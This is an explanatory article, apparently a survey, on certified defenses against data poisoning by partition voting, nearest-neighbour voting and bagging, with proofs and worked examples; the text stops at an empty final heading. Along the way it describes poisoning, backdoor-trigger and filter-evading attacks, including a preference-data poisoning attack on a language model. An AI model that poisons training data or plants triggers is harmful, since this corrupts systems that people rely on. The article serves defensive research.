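# Certified defenses against poisoned training instances by bagging and voting, and their exposure to changed test inputs

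## Poisoned data, changed inputs and what a certificate promises

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or a digit for a scanned image. It learns to do this from a set of training instances. Each instance is one whole example, made up of its features (measured values, such as the pixels of an image or the columns of a table row) and its label. Data poisoning means deliberately altering the training set to make the resulting classifier produce particular mistakes, or more mistakes overall. A certified defense is a training method that comes with a proof. For a given prediction, the proof gives a number of instances that can be poisoned without changing that prediction.

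Many systems learn from data that strangers supply, so an attacker may need only a user account to poison the training data, as Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey of the field by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), describes an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker sends spam containing many words from ordinary correspondence, and after training on it, the filter begins to score ordinary correspondence as spam.

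Most certified defenses train many models on small parts of the training data and have them vote, so a few poisoned instances can change only a few votes. Their proofs cover only changes to the training data, so they do not apply to an attacker who can also alter the test input.

### Two arguments, three attacks

Training and prediction normally happen at different times, but studying poisoning is easier if we treat them as a single function f, where f(T, x) is the label that a model trained on the training set T gives to the test input x. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) used this formulation in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, and later work on certificates has mostly kept it.

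An attacker can change the training set T, the test input x, or both. A poisoning attack replaces T with an altered set U and leaves the input alone, so the classifier returns f(U, x). A test-time attack, which researchers usually call evasion, leaves the training set clean and changes x to x′, for instance by altering a few pixels, so the classifier returns f(T, x′). In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model learns to react to some pattern, the trigger, and later adds the trigger to a test input. The classifier then returns f(U, x′).

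*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) distinguishes the attacks by giving the attacker four budgets: how many training instances may change, how far the features of each may move, how far its label may move, and how far the test input may move. Setting the last budget to zero leaves a poisoning attack, and setting the first to zero leaves a test-time attack. If only labels may change, the attack is label flipping, a restricted kind of poisoning that several early certificates addressed. The attacker in this framework can replace training instances but cannot insert or delete them, so it is more limited than the attacker in most of the voting literature.

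### Whole instances or a few features

An instance-wise attack inserts, deletes or replaces whole training instances. Proofs about such attacks usually measure the change between two training sets T and U by the size of their symmetric difference, written T ⊖ U, which is the set of instances that belong to T or to U but not to both. This size is the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one set into the other. Suppose T contains a, b, c and d, and an attacker changes it to U, which contains a, b, c, e and g. The symmetric difference contains d, e and g, so its size is 3. The attacker has replaced d with e, which counts as two changes, and inserted g, which counts as one.

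The convention varies between papers, which matters when comparing their results. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the symmetric difference. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) subtracts the number of instances the two sets share from the size of the larger set. This gives 5 − 3 = 2 in the example, because a replacement now counts as one change rather than two. A certificate of nine therefore covers nine replacements under the second convention but only four under the first.

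Neither convention suits an attacker who changes a small part of every instance. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) gives the example of a sensor network in which each sensor supplies one column of a table. An attacker who controls one sensor can alter one feature in every training and test instance, and so reach a poisoning rate of 100 percent.

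CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has a training set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Completely overwriting one photograph changes all 1,024 of its pixels but produces a symmetric difference of only two. If an attacker instead alters the same pixel in every photograph, only one feature is affected, but the symmetric difference can reach 100,000. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, instance-wise certificates usually cover poisoning rates of about one percent or less. Goldblum and colleagues mention an attack that does perturb every image, making models trained on the data useless. A company might apply it to its own images to stop competitors from learning from them.

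### Why researchers wanted proofs

The older defense against poisoning was to filter out, before training, any instances that seemed anomalous. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters, which used measures including distance from the class average, distance from the nearest neighbors, and training loss. Earlier published attacks failed against these filters, but Koh and colleagues designed new ones to evade them. For example, a filter that discards isolated points will miss poisoned points that are tightly clustered together. With 3 percent poisoned data, the new attacks raised a linear classifier's test error from 3 to 24 percent on Enron emails and from 12 to 29 percent on IMDB film reviews.

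The filters would have seemed sound if tested only against the earlier attacks. More testing does not solve this problem, because the possible attacks are practically unlimited and, as Steinhardt and colleagues argue, success against known attacks cannot rule out a new one that works. Jia and colleagues describe the cycle of broken defenses and new attacks as a cat-and-mouse game that certified defenses were meant to end.

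### The pointwise certificate

A pointwise certificate is a guarantee about one prediction. Fix a training set T and a test input x. The prediction has a certificate of size r if

f(U, x) = f(T, x) for every training set U with |T ⊖ U| ≤ r.

The statement covers every poisoned set U within the given distance. The inserted instances can be anything, including mislabeled or absurd examples and instances optimized at length by an attacker who knows the training algorithm, the data and x. The statement also holds for any data distribution.

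The input x and the training procedure f, including every random choice inside f, stay fixed. The same x appears on both sides of the equation, and f(U, x′) does not appear. Keeping f fixed takes some work with neural networks, because the result of training normally depends on the order of the data and on random initial values. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the instances before training and set the random seeds in advance, so that the same set of instances always produces the same model. Jia and colleagues instead allow random sampling and estimate the vote shares from a finite number of trained models, so their computed certificates hold with a chosen level of confidence.

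The training set T in the definition can be clean or poisoned. In practice a defender seldom has clean data and must compute the certificate on whatever arrived. The guarantee still holds because distance is the same in both directions. If the defender computes a certificate of size r on the poisoned set U, and the attacker made at most r insertions and deletions, then the unknown clean set is within distance r of U. Training on the clean set would therefore have given the same label.

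That label may still be wrong, because a pointwise certificate guarantees that the prediction is constant, whether or not it is correct. In *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, a plain-language account of the work on label flipping, Rosenfeld (2020) writes that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". He argues that this is the more useful guarantee for decisions such as a loan or parole, because it rules out the possibility that somebody tampered with the data to force a particular outcome. However, a classifier that ignores its training data and always answers "no" would have perfect certificates, so the size of a certificate means little unless the accuracy is also reported.

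The size of a certificate also varies from input to input, so no single robustness figure applies to all of a defense's predictions. In a voting defense, the size grows with the vote gap, which is the winning class's lead over its closest rival. An input on which nearly all the models agree can have a large certificate, while a borderline one has a certificate of zero.

Finally, the certified number is a lower bound on how many changes an attacker needs. A certificate of nine means that nine changes cannot succeed, but ten may also fail. The usual proofs treat each model as a black box and assume that a model exposed to even one poisoned instance may vote however the attacker likes. Real models are rarely that easy to control. Jia and colleagues prove that, for their method, no larger certificate is possible without further assumptions about how the models learn. *Exact Certification of Neural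 Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains much larger guarantees against label flipping by analyzing how the individual models respond to changed labels instead of only counting their votes.

Experiments on language models support the same conclusion. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports attacks on the model OLMo-1B with three different targets, in which 10 percent of a set of preference data was manipulated. At the lower of two output randomness settings, the attack succeeded in 9 to 36 percent of cases against a single model and in less than 2 percent against an ensemble of 20. The experiments used an attack framework from earlier work, though, and the history of data cleaning is a reason for caution about such results. A better attack could raise these success rates, but the lower bound will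 still hold.

### Scoring a defense over a test set

To compare defenses, researchers need to condense many certificates into a few figures. The most common is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certificate has at least a stated size. Certified accuracy always depends on that size. The following results for five test inputs are invented as an example.

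| Test input | Label correct? | Certificate size |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 12 |
| B | yes | 7 |
| C | yes | 3 |
| D | yes | 0 |
| E | no | 9 |

At size 0, certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, which is four of five, or 80 percent. At size 3 it is 60 percent, because D has dropped out. At size 4 only A and B remain, which gives 40 percent, and beyond size 12 it is zero. Input E never counts because its prediction is wrong, even though that prediction is stable against nine changes.

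Median certified robustness reduces the curve to one number, the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50 percent. Because certified accuracy falls in steps, in practice one reports the largest size at which it is still at least 50 percent, which is 3 here. Hammoudeh and Lowd get the same value by assigning minus infinity to every misclassified input and taking the ordinary median, in this case of minus infinity, 0, 3, 7 and 12.

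A defense that misclassifies more than half its inputs has no meaningful median. In Levine and Feizi's 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, the version with 50 models had an accuracy of 70 percent and a median of 9 insertions or deletions. With 1,000 models, the accuracy fell to 45 percent, so they could not report a median. The median also doesn't reflect how large the certificates above it are. If A's certificate in the table rose from 12 to 500, the median would still be 3.

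Both measures are computed as if the attacker could choose a different poisoned set for each test input. Levine and Feizi note that a real attacker must use one set for all inputs, though fooling different inputs may require different sets. Certified accuracy at size r is therefore a lower bound on test-set accuracy after any single attack of size r, and the true worst-case accuracy may be well above it.

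### Guarantees on average accuracy

The phrase "certified defense" was in use before pointwise certificates existed, but with a different meaning. Steinhardt and colleagues studied a defender who removes outliers and then trains a classifier by minimizing a convex loss, a measure of error with no misleading local minima. They asked how large the average loss on new data could become, at worst, if an attacker added a fixed fraction of poisoned instances.

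Their argument replaces this quantity, which is very hard to compute, with a manageable one in three steps. First, the loss on new data is close to the loss on the clean training data if the training set is large enough and the model does not overfit. Second, loss is never negative, so the loss on the clean data cannot exceed the loss on the clean and poisoned data together. Third, if removing outliers has little effect on the clean data, the calculation can treat all of it as still present. The problem then becomes a game in which the attacker picks the worst instances that would pass the filter and the defender picks the best model for the combined data. An upper bound on the value of that game is an approximate bound on the damage. The first and third steps are assumptions, and the guarantee depends on both.

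On two easy two-class image tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish, the method gave upper bounds of 7 and 10 percent error even with 30 percent poisoned data. Pointwise certificates against inserted instances tolerate a far smaller share of poison, but these bounds relied on a filter that used the true average of each class, which no real defender has. When the filter instead estimated the averages from the poisoned data, an attack of the same size pushed the error on the digits to 40 percent. Steinhardt and colleagues offer the bounds as a tool for the design stage, because computing them requires the clean data.

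Even a valid bound of this kind doesn't guarantee any individual prediction. An error rate of at most 7 percent allows about 70 mistakes in 1,000 inputs, and the attacker could choose one of them in advance. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed the pointwise certificate for an adversary who picks a test input and tailors the poisoned data to it. Their defense covered only label flipping. On the dog and fish images, it kept a certified accuracy of 81.3 percent against an adversary able to push an undefended classifier's accuracy below 1 percent.

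## Disjoint partitions: one instance changes at most one vote

Levine and Feizi extended the pointwise certificate from flipped labels to inserted and deleted instances with Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). DPA divides the training set into K parts that share no instances, trains one base model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. An inserted instance goes into one part, so it can change only that model's vote. To change the prediction, an attacker needs enough instances to close the vote gap.

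### From instances to votes

DPA assigns instances to parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each instance into a whole number. The remainder after dividing that number by K is the part number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. If the pixels of a scanned digit add up to 26,233 and K is 1,200, the remainder is 1,033, so the image goes into part 1,033. The hash values should range well beyond K so that the remainders spread evenly and the parts have similar sizes. MNIST, a standard set of scanned handwritten digits, has n = 60,000 training images, so with K = 1,200 each part holds about m = 50 images.

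Each base model then trains independently on its own part. Levine and Feizi used neural networks, but any deterministic learning algorithm works. To classify a test input, the ensemble collects one label from each base model and returns the most common one. Ties go to the class with the lower index, so a tie between the digits 3 and 8 goes to 3.

The defense combines only the models' final answers, so a corrupted model can change only its own vote. Federated averaging, a technique for training on data spread over many devices, also trains separate models on separate data, but it repeatedly averages their parameters, so one corrupted model can influence all the others. Levine and Feizi expect a guarantee for this method to be difficult to derive, because a network's output depends on its parameters in a complicated way.

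Training K models needn't take K times as long, because each sees only a fraction of the data. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, also made the networks narrower as K grew. They trained 16 small networks in 2.9 hours on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network. Prediction was slower because every test image has to pass through all the models. The ensemble took between 78 and 119 seconds to classify 50,000 images, while the single network took about 14.

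### Why the hash may depend only on the instance

The argument that one instance changes at most one vote requires that each instance belong to one part regardless of what else is in the training set, and that a part the attacker has not changed produce the same model as before. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) applies the same voting scheme to software that writes programs from sample inputs and outputs, and uses the same two conditions to show that changing r examples changes at most r votes.

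A small example shows how the first condition can fail. Suppose a defender deals six instances, a to f, in turn to three parts, giving {a, d}, {b, e} and {c, f}. If an attacker inserts an instance, z, between c and d, every later instance moves along one place, and the parts become {a, z, f}, {b, d} and {c, e}. All three parts have changed, so all three models may vote differently. With 1,200 parts, a single insertion near the beginning of the list could change nearly every vote, and no certificate above zero would hold.

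Sorting the instances before assigning them to parts in turn doesn't help, because an attacker can design an instance that sorts into the middle and moves the instances after it to different parts. Grouping similar instances with a clustering algorithm also fails, because one inserted instance can shift the boundaries between groups. Assigning each instance by a hash of its own contents avoids both problems. Instance d then goes to the same part whether or not z is present, even if a is deleted or the file is reordered.

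The condition is slightly stricter than necessary. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved a general version in which the hash may also depend on data the defender knows to be clean, but not on any other item the attacker could have altered. In a network of linked documents, for example, a defender who trusts the documents but not the links can assign each link to a part by hashing the contents of the two documents it connects.

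The hash doesn't need to be secret. An attacker who knows that DPA adds up pixel values can brighten an image slightly to send it to a chosen part, but the certificate covers this because it holds for every poisoned set within the stated distance. Putting several instances in one part would waste them, since that part has only one vote. According to Wang and Feizi, some researchers have wrongly assumed from the pixel sum that attackers can easily target a particular base model. Wang and Feizi multiply each pixel by a random weight before adding, which makes targeting harder and makes two different images very unlikely to receive the same hash value.

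### Why training must be repeatable

A certificate compares the results of two training runs, only one of which takes place. If training the base models involves randomness, models trained on unchanged parts of the data might vote differently in the second run, and the number of poisoned instances no longer limits the number of changed votes.

Levine and Feizi prevent this by fixing the random seeds and sorting the data. A seed is the number software starts from when generating random choices, and each base model uses the number of its part as its seed. If all the models shared one random generator, an extra instance in part 1 could use up extra random numbers, and every later model would start from different values.

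The proof would also hold if every model had the same seed, but models with a common seed tend to make the same mistakes. In one MNIST experiment with 3,000 models, separate seeds raised the ensemble's accuracy from 91.6 to 93.9 percent, even though the average base model became slightly less accurate.

Levine and Feizi sort each part by comparing the images pixel by pixel, with the label as one more value. Wang and Feizi sort by hash value instead, which is faster because each comparison involves a single number.

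A base model can also depend on other parts through preprocessing that seems harmless. Image classifiers usually rescale pixel values using the average and spread of the training data. The code that Levine and Feizi adapted for MNIST calculated these constants from the entire training set, even when the model trained on a small subset, so one very bright inserted image would have altered the input to all K models. Levine and Feizi corrected this by calculating the constants separately for each part.

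Seeds and sorting may not make training repeatable on modern hardware. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and graphics processors do not always add in the same order. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) describes training runs that used the same seeds and data order but produced different models. As of 2026, the documentation of PyTorch, the software that Levine and Feizi used, warns that results may differ between releases and platforms even with identical seeds, although users can select deterministic versions of some operations. These settings work only within one type of processor. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on different types of processor can have similar accuracy but make very different individual predictions.

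The theorem remains valid, but these differences restrict it to comparisons in which both training runs use the same software and hardware, with deterministic operations throughout. A defender who retrains on a new type of processor has a different classifier and must recalculate its certificates.

### The theorem and its proof

Let v(c) be the number of base models that vote for class c on the test input x after training on T. Suppose that c is the winning class, and define

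r = ⌊ ( v(c) − max over c′ ≠ c of [ v(c′) + t(c′) ] ) / 2 ⌋,

where t(c′) is 1 if c′ has a lower index than c, and 0 otherwise. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. The term t(c′) gives one extra vote to any rival that would win a tie. The theorem states that f(U, x) = f(T, x) = c for every training set U with |T ⊖ U| ≤ r.

The proof follows the poisoned instances through the method:

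1. An instance that belongs to only one of T and U has one hash value, so it affects one part. Since T and U differ by at most r instances, at most r parts differ.
2. The other parts contain exactly the same instances under T and U. Training is deterministic, so these parts produce the same models, which vote as before. At most r votes change.
3. A changed vote can cost the winner one vote and give a rival one vote, so it narrows the gap between them by at most two. After r changes, the gap has narrowed by at most 2r.
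4. By the definition of r, the original gap was at least 2r for a rival with a higher index than c, and at least 2r + 1 for a rival with a lower index. The remaining gap is therefore at least 0 in the first case, where c wins the tie, and at least 1 in the second, where c is still ahead. Class c wins against every rival.

The first step fails if the hash depends on other instances, because one insertion can then change many parts. The second fails if training isn't repeatable, because identical parts can then produce different votes. The proof doesn't depend on the models' architecture, their accuracy or how the attacker constructed the poison.

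Suppose K = 1,200 and the votes on some input are 700 for the winner, 300 for the runner-up and 200 for a third class. If the winner has the lowest class index, r = ⌊(700 − 300) / 2⌋ = 200. The table shows what happens as an attacker converts the winner's votes into votes for the runner-up, one at a time.

| Votes converted | Winner | Runner-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 300 | unchanged |
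| 199 | 501 | 499 | unchanged |
| 200 | 500 | 500 | tie, which the lower index wins |
| 201 | 499 | 501 | runner-up wins |

If the runner-up has the lower index, it wins the tie at 500 votes each, so 200 changes are enough to alter the prediction. The formula accounts for this by giving the runner-up an extra vote, so r = ⌊(700 − 301) / 2⌋ = 199. The tie rule affects the certificate only when the gap between the two leading classes is even. With 700 votes against 299, the gap is 401, and the certificate is 200 whichever class wins ties.

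The third class doesn't affect the result here, because the attack that changes the fewest votes moves them from the winner to the runner-up. Making the third class win would require closing a gap of 500, and moving one of its votes to the runner-up narrows the winner's lead by only one.

A certificate of 200 covers any mix of up to 200 insertions and deletions. It covers only 100 replacements, since each counts as two changes and may affect two parts. The largest possible certificate is half of K, or 600 in this example, and requires all the models to agree. Using more models allows larger certificates but leaves each model with less data, and this trade-off limits how much poison the method can tolerate in practice.

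### The worst-case assumption

The third step of the proof assumes that a single poisoned instance can make its base model return any label the attacker chooses. To change the certified prediction in the example, the attacker would need to place one poisoned instance in each of 201 of the 700 parts whose models vote for the winner, and each instance would have to switch its model's vote to the runner-up.

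Wang and Feizi's experiments suggest that a single instance often has much less effect than this. They pasted a 16-by-16-pixel black square into a few training images and changed their labels to one target class. They then pasted the same square into the test images and counted how many the classifier assigned to that class. With 32 poisoned images, the attack succeeded on 70 percent of test images against a single network, but on only 23 percent against an ensemble of 16. No certificate from 16 votes can exceed 8 instances, so the ensemble resisted a much larger attack than the theorem covers.

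Dividing the data leaves the proportion of poisoned images about the same in each part but reduces the number used to train each model. Here, each model received two on average, which was often too few to teach it to associate the square with the target class. With 384 poisoned images, or 24 per model, the attack succeeded in about 97 percent of cases. These results cover one simple attack and are not a guarantee, but they show why researchers have tried to obtain larger certificates by analyzing the base models.

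### Flipped labels and trusted images

Levine and Feizi also designed a variant for label flipping, Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA). Semi-supervised learning combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones. In SS-DPA, each base model may use all the training images without their labels, plus the labels in its own part. The attacker cannot change the images, so a flipped label still affects only one part even though the models share them.

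The method has four steps:

1. Sort all the training images by their pixel values, ignoring the labels.
2. Deal the sorted images out to the K parts in turn, so that the parts are as equal in size as possible.
3. Train a feature extractor, a network that converts an image into a compact description, on all the images without labels.
4. For each part, train a classifier on the extracted features and that part's labels, then let the K classifiers vote.

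Dealing out sorted instances is safe when an attacker can only flip labels, because the order ignores labels and a flip therefore moves no image. It was unsafe in ordinary DPA because an inserted instance could shift everything after it. Levine and Feizi prefer sorting to hashing because hashing produces parts of uneven size. Having unusually few labels tends to lower a model's accuracy more than having unusually many raises it, so equal parts give better models on average. With 3,000 models on MNIST, replacing hashing with sorting raised the average base model's accuracy from 55 to 58 percent and the median certified robustness from 606 to 645 flipped labels. On CIFAR-10 the difference was slight.

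The feature extractors learn from tasks that need no human labels. One of them, RotNet, learns to predict how far an image has been rotated. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used SimCLR, which learns to match differently altered copies of the same image. Training the extractor once and sharing it among the K models keeps the amount of computation manageable, whereas many other semi-supervised methods would have to process all the images again for each model.

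The formula for r is the same as before, but r now counts flipped labels. The votes 700, 300 and 200 give a certificate of 200 flips when the winner has the lowest index. The general DPA theorem would cover only 100, because it treats each flip as a replacement. The shared features also raise the base models' average accuracy, which was 89 percent with 50 models on CIFAR-10, compared with 56 percent in ordinary DPA.

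An extreme version of SS-DPA shows how much a classifier can learn from unlabeled images. To distinguish the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST, Levine and Feizi divided the 13,007 training images into two clusters without using the labels, then gave each base model a single labeled image, so that K = n. Each model gives a test image the same label as its labeled image if both fall in the same cluster, and the opposite label otherwise. The ensemble was 95.5 percent accurate, and every prediction was certified against up to 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8 percent of the training set. The two digits form such distinct clusters that the labels only determine which cluster is which, and an attacker would have to flip thousands of labels to change that majority vote.

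The theorem holds only if the images are clean, because altering or inserting even one can change the shared features for all K models. This is a realistic danger, since unlabeled data often comes from unchecked sources. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an attack that requires control of only 0.1 percent of the unlabeled data, while comparable attacks on fully supervised learning that leave the labels correct require 1 percent of the labeled data. That attack exploits methods that guess labels for the unlabeled examples and then train on the guesses, which RotNet and SimCLR do not do. It still shows that data without labels can be poisoned. SS-DPA suits defenders who collected the examples themselves but relied on others, such as hired annotators, to label them.

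### Nearest neighbors as voters

Some classifiers work by voting but need no separate models. A nearest-neighbor classifier stores the training instances, finds those most similar to the test input and returns their most common label. Each of these neighbors in effect votes for its own label. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that this vote has a certificate of the same form as DPA's.

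A classifier that always uses the 1,200 nearest instances might count votes of 700, 300 and 200. If an attacker inserts an instance very close to the test input, it replaces the most distant neighbor. At worst, the old neighbor voted for the winner and the new one votes for the runner-up, so the gap narrows by two. Deleting a neighbor brings in the next nearest instance, which at worst has the same effect. The certificate is therefore 200 if the winner wins ties and 199 if it doesn't. In this paper, ties go to the class with the higher index, the reverse of the rule in DPA.

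A replacement also changes only one neighbor, because the new instance takes the place of the old one. The certificate therefore covers 200 replacements, whereas DPA's certificate covers 100 with the same votes. A variant of the classifier uses every instance within a fixed distance of the test input, however many there are, so an insertion or deletion narrows the gap by only one, and a replacement by two.

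The two conditions from DPA are simpler here. Each instance is a single voter, and there is no training process to make repeatable, but several instances may be equally far from the test input. Choosing among them at random could change votes without an attack, so Jia and colleagues rank the instances in a fixed way, for example by a hash of their features and label. This hash only breaks ties in distance, whereas DPA uses a hash to assign instances to parts.

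The worst-case assumption is also realistic here. The attacker completely controls a poisoned instance's vote, because the vote is the label the attacker gave it. An attacker who relabeled 201 of the winner's 700 neighbors would change the prediction in the example, so analyzing the voters more closely could not improve the certificate. In DPA, by contrast, one cannot tell from the vote count alone how much poison a base model can withstand.

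Jia and colleagues compared their classifiers with DPA and with bagging, which trains base models on random samples, after adjusting the methods to similar accuracy without an attack. With 1,000 poisoned instances on MNIST, they report that the fixed-distance classifier's certified accuracy is 40.8 percent higher than DPA's and 22.9 percent higher than bagging's. Some of this advantage comes from counting a replacement once instead of twice, and some from a technique that certifies several test inputs together.

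Nearest-neighbor voting works only if similar instances tend to have the same label, which is often untrue when images are compared by their raw pixels. The defense therefore describes each image by the directions of its edges, using a fixed formula that an attacker cannot poison. With features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned instances rose by 43 percent. The certificate then assumes that nobody poisoned CLIP's training data, which is the same kind of trust that SS-DPA requires.

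The number of neighbors must also be fixed in advance. Jia and colleagues used 5,000 in most experiments, since a large group allows a large vote gap. Users often choose the number by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out portions of the training data and keeping the one that works best. A poisoned instance could then change the number and so add or remove many voters at once. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) therefore analyzes the choice of number together with the vote. Its method first cautiously estimates what the attacker could achieve, then searches for a set of changes that alters the prediction, so it can prove some predictions robust and show that others are not.

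## Random subsamples: the certificate for bagging

DPA sends each training instance to exactly one base model. In bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, every base model trains on its own random sample of the training set, so a poisoned instance may reach many models or none. Leo Breiman introduced bagging in 1996 to make predictions more accurate, and *Bagging Classifiers for Fighting Poisoning Attacks in Adversarial Classification Tasks* (2011) proposed it as a defense, without a proof. In 2020, Jia and colleagues showed that ordinary bagging already has a certificate, whatever the learning algorithm.

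### An ensemble of every possible subsample

Bagging builds a subsample by drawing m instances uniformly at random, with replacement, from the n in the training set. A base model trains on the subsample and then labels the test input x. This label is random because the draw is random, and training may be random too. Jia and colleagues write p(c) for the probability that the label is class c and call this the label probability. The ensemble predicts the class with the highest label probability.

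This ensemble is an idealization, because calculating the exact label probabilities would mean training a model on every possible subsample. With n = 60,000 and m = 100, the number of possible subsamples has 478 digits. In practice, a defender trains perhaps K = 1,000 models and estimates the probabilities from their votes. The proof is easier to follow if the probabilities are treated as known at first.

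### How far poison can move the label probabilities

Suppose an attacker replaces r of the n training instances. One random draw misses the replaced instances with probability 1 − r/n, and a subsample of m draws misses them all with probability (1 − r/n)^m. If the attacker replaces 100 of 60,000 instances and m is 100, about 85 percent of subsamples contain only untouched instances. Models trained on these subsamples behave as they did before the attack. The attacker may control the votes of the models trained on the other 15 percent.

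Let q be the share of subsamples that contain a replaced instance. In the worst case, the models trained on these subsamples all voted for the winner c before the replacement and all vote for a rival b after it. The winner's probability p(c) then falls by q and the rival's probability p(b) rises by q, so the prediction stays the same if p(c) − p(b) is greater than 2q. This is the same argument as for disjoint partitions, with shares of all possible models in place of vote counts.

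Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, derive the certificate in an elementary way, by counting every subsample with a poisoned instance against the winner. Jia and colleagues use the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. A test is a rule for accepting or rejecting the idea that an observation came from a particular random source. The lemma identifies the best test for telling two sources apart. This test ranks all observations by how much more likely they are under the first source than under the second, and accepts from the top down. Any other test that accepts at least as often under the first source as this one does must also accept at least as often under the second.

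Here the two sources are random sampling from the clean set T and from the poisoned set U. The observation is a subsample, and the base model is the test, which accepts when it votes for c. The defender knows how often the test accepts under T and wants to find the lowest possible rate under U. By the lemma, the worst case is a model that votes for c on the subsamples that are most likely under T relative to U.

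A subsample that contains an instance the attacker removed can come only from T, and one that contains an instance the attacker added can come only from U. Each subsample made up entirely of shared instances can come from either set, with probability 1/n^m under T and 1/(n′)^m under U, where n′ is the number of instances in U.

In the worst case for the winner, all the subsamples with a removed instance used to produce votes for c, and those votes disappear. In the worst case for the defender's other concern, the rival, all the subsamples with an added instance produce votes for b. If T and U share s instances, the label probabilities after the attack, written p′, satisfy

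p′(c) ≥ (n/n′)^m · [p(c) − 1 + (s/n)^m]

p′(b) ≤ (n/n′)^m · p(b) + 1 − (s/n′)^m.

The winner is safe if the lower bound on p′(c) exceeds the upper bound on p′(b). Multiplying both by (n′/n)^m and rearranging gives the general condition:

p(c) − p(b) > 1 + (n′/n)^m − 2(s/n)^m.

An attacker who may change r instances in any way can choose the size of the poisoned set, so the condition must hold for every n′ from n − r to n + r, with s = max(n, n′) − r. The certificate is the largest r that meets this requirement. A replacement counts as one change here but as two in DPA.

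### Replacements, deletions and insertions

The condition becomes simpler if the attacker can make only one kind of change. Let g be the gap p(c) − p(b). The last column of the table gives the certificate for n = 60,000, m = 100 and label probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so g = 0.6.

| Attack | The prediction cannot change if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | r < n · (1 − (1 − g/2)^(1/m)) | 213 |
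| Deletion | r < n · (1 − (1 − g)^(1/m)) | 547 |
| Insertion | r < n · ((1 + g)^(1/m) − 1) | 282 |

With 213 replacements, 29.93 percent of subsamples contain a replaced instance. At worst, the winner's probability falls to 0.5007 and the rival's rises to 0.4993. One more replacement could put the rival ahead.

Deletion is a weaker attack because it removes votes without creating new ones. The 547 deleted instances appeared in almost 60 percent of the original subsamples. Even if all those subsamples produced votes for the winner, the winner would keep slightly more than 20 percent of the original total, and the rival would still have 20 percent. Insertion creates new votes but leaves the old ones split 80 to 20. With 282 insertions, 37 percent of the new subsamples contain an inserted instance, slightly too few to put the rival ahead.

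Replacement combines the two effects. In this example, an attacker who can mix all three kinds of change does no better than one who only replaces instances, so the general certificate is also 213. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, the results for replacement alone also matched those for unrestricted attacks.

These numbers compare well with DPA's. A partition into 600 parts also gives each model about 100 instances. If the votes split 480 to 120, the same 80 to 20 ratio, DPA certifies 180 insertions or deletions, or 90 replacements. Part of the difference arises because each replacement can affect two parts in DPA. Random sampling also reduces the share of models that the poison reaches. An attacker on DPA can spread 180 instances over 180 parts, which is 30 percent of the models. The same 180 instances reach only 26 percent of random subsamples, because some subsamples receive several,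 and the attacker cannot prevent this.

The exact theorem also subtracts two rounding terms from g, because the proof requires probabilities that are whole multiples of 1/n^m. Chen and colleagues avoid these terms and describe their certificate as tighter for that reason. In the example, each term is smaller than 10^−477, so the improvement has no practical effect.

### Estimating the probabilities

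The defender trains K models on K random subsamples and counts their votes on x. Each class's share of the votes estimates its label probability, but may be too high or too low by chance. A certificate therefore needs a lower bound on the winner's probability and an upper bound on the rival's. Jia and colleagues calculate both with the Clopper-Pearson method (1934). The winner's lower bound is the smallest probability at which the chance of getting at least the observed number of votes reaches a small chosen level, which is the risk that the bound is wrong.

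Training 1,000 new models for every test input would take too long, so all test inputs share the same models. This creates more opportunities for error, so Jia and colleagues limit the total error probability to 0.1 percent. They divide it equally among the test inputs, then divide each input's share among the classes. The first division is called the Bonferroni correction, and it works because the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances. With 10,000 test images and ten classes, each bound may fail with a probability of at most one in 100 million.

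Such strict bounds reduce the certificates. If 800 of 1,000 models vote for the winner and 200 for the rival, the bounds are about 0.72 and 0.28 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, and the certificate in the example falls from 213 replacements to about 150. For a single test input, which needs no correction, it would be about 170. Training more models raises the corrected certificate, to about 194 with 10,000 models and the same split.

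If the winner's lower bound isn't above the rival's upper bound, the method abstains, returning neither a label nor a certificate. An abstention counts as a wrong answer in certified accuracy. The method would abstain on a vote split of 580 to 420, whereas the deterministic partition method would certify the same votes against 80 insertions or deletions.

### What the error probability covers

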